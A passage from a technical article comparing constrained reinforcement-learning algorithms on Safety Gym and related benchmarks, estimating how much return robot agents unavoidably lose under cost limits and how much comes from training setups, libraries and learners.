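Across all 40 navigation tasks, though, CPO's average cost exceeded the limit on 25. TRPO-Lagrangian's exceeded it on 21 and PPO-Lagrangian's on 15, some by a small margin. CPO is still the least reliable of the three, but the Lagrangian methods no longer look dependable.

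The results table on OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* largely agrees with SafePO's on the tasks both cover. On PointGoal1, it lists returns of 25.4 for PPO, 13.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, 18.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 20.5 for CPO. On CarGoal2, the corresponding returns are 29.9, 1.6, 3.7 and 3.6. The agreement is reassuring, but mostly the same team wrote both libraries. OmniSafe's table has no Doggo tasks.

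Two agents did much better on CarGoal2, using a training method that ends an episode once the cost reaches the limit. The PPO version earned a return of 6.6 at a cost of 25, and the TRPO version earned 7.1 at a cost of 23. These returns are about twice those of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which both exceeded the limit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ending the episode keeps the agent from adding more cost. In the ordinary task, the robot would have to stop itself once it reached the limit.

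### The choice of unconstrained agent

All of the losses above are relative to PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are both modifications of TRPO, so comparing them with plain TRPO isolates the effect of the limit better. The choice of baseline makes little difference over the 18 Safety Gym tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian's average return is 67% below PPO's and 70% below TRPO's. On the Point tasks, TRPO's return was 1.436 times PPO's, so TRPO-Lagrangian's loss rises from 44% relative to PPO to 61% relative to TRPO. CPO seems to lose nothing relative to PPO on those tasks, but it loses 30% relative to TRPO.

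The effect can be larger on a single task. In OmniSafe's results for Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, CPO's return of 1,714 is 16% below TRPO's, 27% below PPO's, and 47% below that of basic policy gradient, an older and simpler algorithm.

Sometimes the measured loss is negative. On PointCircle2, Point earns reward by moving around a circle and must not leave a marked zone. SafePO's unconstrained PPO earned 54.39, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 82.62 with a cost of 6.63. Three other algorithms, including CPO, also met the cost limit and earned at least 79. An unconstrained agent can use any policy, including a safe one, so PPO fell at least 28 points short of the best return it could have earned.

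That conclusion depends on every agent having faced the same task, and the scores give some reason to doubt this. On PointCircle2, five algorithms scored between 79 and 85, while the other four, including PPO, scored between 41 and 54. Scores split similarly on all the Circle tasks for Point and Car, which may be because the runs were set up differently.

The same thing also happened on tasks without this split. On RacecarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 13.4 at a cost of 19, while PPO earned 11.3 at a cost of 106. On PointPush1, PPO scored 0.82, and a Lagrangian method called RCPO scored 4.35 within the cost limit. PPO had barely learned to push the box, so the difference between its return and a constrained agent's is a poor measure of the return lost to the safety constraint on that task.

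### Differences between code bases and runs

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO by running some of the same algorithms from other libraries, including OpenAI's original code and an independent library, RL-Safety-Algorithms. The next table gives returns as a fraction of PPO's, with the cost in brackets as a multiple of the limit. A bracketed figure above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit.

| Task and algorithm | SafePO | OpenAI's code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
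|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (2.38) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.79) |
| Humanoid velocity, CPO | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.83) |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.91) | 0.65 (0.94) | 0.33 (0.72) |
| PointGoal1, CPO | 0.78 (1.10) | 0.81 (1.99) | 0.28 (2.05) |

On the humanoid task, TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in both of the older libraries, but its return was 95% lower than PPO's in one and 29% lower in the other. Because the task and the limit were the same, the unavoidable loss was also the same and could be no more than 29%, so at least 66 percentage points of the larger loss came from the training.

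The comparison also helps explain CPO's improvement since 2019. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's version of CPO still ended with a cost of twice the limit, while SafePO's ended 10% above the limit with nearly the same return. On PointButton1, SafePO's version had a lower cost than OpenAI's (1.61 times the limit, compared with 3.01), but its return was also lower (0.12, compared with 0.70).

Ji and colleagues summarize each library's results by dividing average return by average cost, and SafePO ranks first. This ratio is a poor measure of performance under a cost limit, because an agent that lowers its cost from 20 to 10 at the same return doubles its score even though it already met the limit of 25.

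The returns of unconstrained agents also vary between libraries. After a million training steps on the swimmer, PPO earned 113 in OmniSafe, 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues point out that Stable-Baselines3 uses settings tailored to each environment, whereas OmniSafe uses one set for all. A constrained agent with a return of 65 would seem to lose 43% of PPO's return compared with the OmniSafe figure and 76% compared with the Stable-Baselines3 figure, but to gain compared with the Tianshou figure.

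Random variation between runs also adds uncertainty. Each 18-task average in Safety Gym comes from 54 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the wide gap between constrained and unconstrained agents. A ranking on one task is less certain because it uses only three runs per algorithm.

OmniSafe's example script uses five seeds, and its results table includes standard deviations, some of them very large. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 13.0 ± 7.0 and its cost was 25.8 ± 35.0, which is too imprecise to show whether the algorithm meets a limit of 25. On CarGoal2, the returns of TRPO-Lagrangian (3.7 ± 1.1) and CPO (3.6 ± 0.9) were effectively equal.

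OmniSafe's *Case Study*, another documentation page, plots the distribution of episode returns and costs for four constrained algorithms over five seeds. This is more informative than an average, but the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Those points could include the most dangerous episodes.

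## How much of the loss is unavoidable

No benchmark directly measures the unavoidable loss, but it can be estimated roughly from the design of the tasks and the results of stronger agents. The design of the velocity tasks makes a large loss unavoidable. On the easier navigation tasks, the best recent agents lose almost no return. How much of the loss is unavoidable on the harder navigation tasks is still unknown.

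### Losses built into the task

In a velocity task, every step above a set speed adds 1 to the cost. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, list these caps, which include 3.21 for the half-cheetah and 0.74 for the hopper. Suppose the reward at each step is simply the speed, the cap is c and the robot's top speed is v. Without a limit, the best return over 1,000 steps is 1,000v. With a limit of 25, the robot can run 25 steps at v and must run the other 975 at c, so it loses a fraction

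0.975 × (1 − c/v)

of its return. A robot that could run at twice the cap loses 49%, however well it trains.

The half-cheetah is close to this idealised runner because its reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. At a limit of 25, it can therefore earn only a little over 3,200. Spoor and colleagues trained half-cheetahs that earned 2,746 and 2,965 at that limit, so better training could not have added much.

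The formula also implies that tightening the limit further reduces return only slightly, since a limit of 0 raises the factor only from 0.975 to 1. When Liu and colleagues cut the limit from 25 to 5, one of their agents lost 2% of its return on the four-legged ant and 8% on a two-legged walker.

In navigation tasks, by contrast, a robot can often steer around a hazard. SafePO's unconstrained PPO agent spent 48 of its 1,000 steps in the hazards of PointGoal1. If a detour takes three steps for every step it replaces, reaching the same goals takes 96 extra steps, which lowers the return by about 9%. PPO-Lagrangian lost 52% of the return. For detours alone to explain that loss, avoiding each unsafe step would have to add about 23 steps.

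### Frontiers traced with trained agents

Spoor and colleagues tried to map the whole trade-off between return and cost. They used PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and four with velocity caps. On each task, they trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and tested three ways of choosing λ at two cost limits. They ran every setting with ten seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

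The resulting return-cost frontiers include three distinct shapes. On PointCircle1, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off. On PointButton1, the frontier is close to a straight line. The hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again.

For the Point robot, the plain λ update gave these returns, with the cost in brackets:

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 25 |
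|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) |
| PointGoal1 | 6.62 (9.1) | 22.83 (25.5) |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.6 (26.7) |
| PointPush1 | 0.6 (8.9) | 4.4 (25.4) |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 made no clear difference on PointCircle1 but cut the return on PointGoal1 by 71%. On PointButton1, the agent earned little return at either limit. Results from a single limit can therefore be misleading about a task, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

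The return of 22.83 on PointGoal1 is also far above the 12.5 that SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian reached in 2023 at the same nominal limit, even though the 2023 agent had a higher cost of 38. The task had not become easier, but the training setup differed. Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps, used networks with two layers of 512 units, rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, and started λ at 1 instead of SafePO's 0.001. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered most, but the training setup accounts for about 10 points of the loss recorded in 2023.

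Even the new frontiers are lower bounds on the true one. Training an agent shows that its return is possible at its cost, but not that no other policy does better. The hopper's frontier flattens and then steepens again, which the true frontier cannot do because it is concave. The hopper's frontier must therefore lie below the true one somewhere, unless its shape comes from noise or from the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied.

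The frontier also changes with the learning algorithm. In a smaller test on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, which learns from stored past experience, and got a frontier that had a different shape and was generally worse. The slope of such a curve reflects both the return lost to safety and the weaknesses of the learning algorithm.

### Better learners at the same limit

If much of the loss comes from training, a stronger learner should recover it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents an agent called SPOWL that recovers it on several tasks. SPOWL learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the rewards and costs that would follow from an action. Before acting, it tries out three-action sequences in this model. It follows the resulting plan only if the plan's predicted return is at least as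 high as that of its ordinary policy and the predicted cost is no higher.

SPOWL builds on the world model of TD-MPC2, an unconstrained agent, so TD-MPC2 is the natural comparison. Latyshev and colleagues trained both for 5 million steps, along with PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 25. The table gives returns, with costs in brackets.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | PPO-Lagrangian | Loss of a SPOWL/TD-MPC2 mixture at cost 25 |
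|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (52) | 26.9 (1.5) | 14.5 (20) | 1% |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 (34) | 18.7 (1.8) | 4.4 (24) | 3% |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 (51) | 31.3 (1.0) | 18.4 (31) | 5% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 (73) | 19.0 (0.3) | 0 (22) | 21% |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 (71) | 38.9 (2.0) | 5.1 (24) | 24% |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 (179) | 13.7 (4.8) | 2.0 (34) | 44% |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 (103) | 10.0 (5.4) | 3.7 (34) | 56% |

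SPOWL is designed to incur almost no cost, so it leaves most of a cost limit of 25 unused. To correct for this, the last column gives the loss of a policy that picks SPOWL or TD-MPC2 at random before each episode, with the odds set so that the average cost is exactly 25. The best feasible policy must do at least as well as this mixture, so the last column is an upper bound on the unavoidable loss, provided TD-MPC2 is close to the best unconstrained agent. If a much better unconstrained agent exists, the unavoidable loss could be larger.

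On PointGoal1, almost all of the loss that earlier benchmarks recorded was avoidable. The steep part of the PPO frontier was also avoidable, since SPOWL earned a return of 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 6.62 at a cost of 9. An easier version of the task probably doesn't explain the difference, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO scored about as well in these runs as in SafePO's.

A stricter cost limit can even make a weak learner less safe. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2 on PointButton1, its return fell from 3.7 to 0.2 and its cost rose from 34 to 44, though the costs varied widely between runs. The best-return curve can't explain this result, because both return and cost got worse.

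World models do not guarantee a small loss of return. SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model agent that also plans ahead, reached very low costs in the same comparison but earned returns of only 12.0 on PointGoal1 and 0.1 on PointButton1. It had previously been tested mainly on camera images, but here it received readings from distance and body sensors.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved on SafeDreamer by using the simulator's true state to help train the world model and the networks that predict return and cost. The finished policy still sees only a camera image. Across five tasks with three runs each, PIGDreamer reached near-zero cost and a higher return than SafeDreamer. Because both finished agents see the same images, the gain reflects better training rather than an easier problem. Extra sensors on the finished robot, by contrast, could raise the best possible return.

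*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and feeds this prediction to the policy. The network receives only the information the policy already has, so the prediction can't change the best possible return. At a cost limit of 10 on PointGoal1, adding the prediction raised CPO's return from 6.3 to 11.6 over five seeds, and the average cost during training fell from 16.1 to 14.9 per 1,000 steps.

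Mani and colleagues blame early penalties for the original loss of return. In a small grid world surrounded by water, an agent that had fallen in a few times rated every square as dangerous and moved back and forth among two or three squares near the start. An agent that also received its true distance from the water learned to reach the goal. But this kind of safety information did not remove the trade-off. In two other environments, return still fell as they gave safety more weight.

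Planning isn't essential either, at least on PointGoal1. Liu and colleagues tested *off-policy* algorithms, which reuse experience from earlier policies, for 3 million steps with five seeds. TD3-Lagrangian, which adds an ordinary Lagrange multiplier to one such algorithm, earned a return of 23.5 at a cost limit of 25 and 22.7 at a limit of 5, with costs of 24.1 and 4.1. Cutting the limit fivefold reduced its return by only 3%.

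Their own method corrects the policy during training. When the agent's cost predictor gives an action too high a cost, the method samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost, and pulls the policy towards it. With TD3 at a cost limit of 25, this cut the final cost on PointGoal1 from 24.1 to 9.6 and left the return almost unchanged at 23.3.

On PointButton1, the same method earned a return of 33.8 at a cost of 8.8. That return is higher than the unconstrained TD-MPC2's, so if the tasks were identical, none of the 56% loss in the table would be unavoidable. But the tasks may differ. Liu and colleagues describe a version with two gremlins and no hazard circles, while Mani and colleagues describe static hazards as well as moving objects. The robot also had 90 distance sensors for each type of object. Until someone runs both agents in the same environment, the unavoidable loss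 on PointButton1 could be anywhere from negligible to more than half.

The choice of policy network may matter too. Most of these agents draw their actions from a bell curve around a single preferred action. A robot facing a hazard may do well to turn left or right, but the average of the two takes it straight into the hazard. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead use a diffusion model, which builds an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several good options at once. They report competitive returns with fewer violations, but they had to add a quadratic penalty because training was unstable with the standard Lagrangian.

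### The price of staying safe while learning

An agent that ends up with a good policy can still take many unsafe steps while learning it. Ray and colleagues point out that a model-free agent, which learns without a world model, has to experience unsafe events before it can learn to avoid them. World-model agents have a similar problem, because a model cannot reliably predict hazards the agent has never encountered. SPOWL was unsafe in 1.33% of its 5 million training steps on PointGoal1, or about 66,500 steps, compared with about 257,500 for TD-MPC2.

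Theory gives a partial answer to how much data safety should require. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study problems with finitely many states and actions and a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, learning takes about as many samples as it would without a limit. If the final policy must meet the limit strictly, the bound grows by a factor of

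1/(ζ(1 − γ))²,

where ζ is the slack, the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit.

The slope of the best-return curve, λ∗, explains this factor. A learner whose cost estimates may be off by Δ must aim for a cost of d − Δ, which gives up about λ∗Δ of return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ∗ can be as large as 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the lost return below ε, the learner may need cost estimates accurate to about εζ(1 − γ), and halving an error takes roughly four times as much data. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 10 out of a maximum discounted cost of 100, the bound on λ∗ is 10 and the factor is its square, 100. At a limit of zero there is no slack, and the bound becomes infinite.

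This theorem covers the safety of the final policy but not safety during learning. Ruiquan Huang, Jing Yang and Yingbin Liang (2022) study safety during learning in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without a reward and later receives a reward function to plan for. They prove that, with high probability, the agent can keep every exploration policy within the limit while needing at most a constant factor more samples than the best known methods without a limit.

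The theorem depends on two strong assumptions, that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe and that the environment has either finitely many states and actions or a special low-rank structure. The limit applies to each policy's average cost, so single episodes may exceed it. Safety Gym agents start from random networks with no safe policy to fall back on, so their early violations do not contradict the theorem.

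### Stricter kinds of limit

A limit of 25 on the average cost still allows many episodes to exceed 25. Liu and colleagues ran their SAC agent through 500 test episodes on PointGoal1. Its average cost was 12.6, about half the limit, but the standard deviation was 16.7, so an episode one standard deviation above the average exceeded 25.

Some methods instead require safety at every step and try to keep the agent inside a *safe set*, the states from which it can remain safe indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues explain that the largest such set is usually unknown, so a learned version may leave out states that are in fact safe. The agent then avoids those states and loses return for no benefit. Requiring safety at every step may unavoidably lose some return, but a safe set that is too small adds to the loss.

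These requirements are equivalent when the limit is zero, because cost is never negative and an average of zero means no unsafe steps in practically any episode. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this limit on six tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a goal. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in at most 3% of episodes on any task, and TRPO-Lagrangian in at most 11%. CPO succeeded in 77% of episodes on PointPush1 and 83% on CarPush1, but its average costs were 5 and 14.

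Yang and colleagues' own agent succeeded in 55% to 88% of episodes, with an average cost below 0.5 on every task. Its learned policy picks a nearby point for the robot to reach, and a planner computes a path there that avoids the obstacles. When they replaced the planner with a policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian, performance collapsed. In a test with a real robot arm, their agent pushed the box to the goal in 8 of 10 trials and TRPO-Lagrangian in none, both without a violation.

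Unlike the other agents, this one relies on obstacles staying still, a sensor that reports their approximate positions, and knowledge of which objects the robot may touch. The results therefore show that an agent can succeed at these tasks with near-zero cost, but not that an agent without this information could learn to do so. Sensor noise reduced the return. When Yang and colleagues gave the planner the exact obstacle positions on one task, the return rose from 4.3 to 10.0 and the cost stayed at zero.
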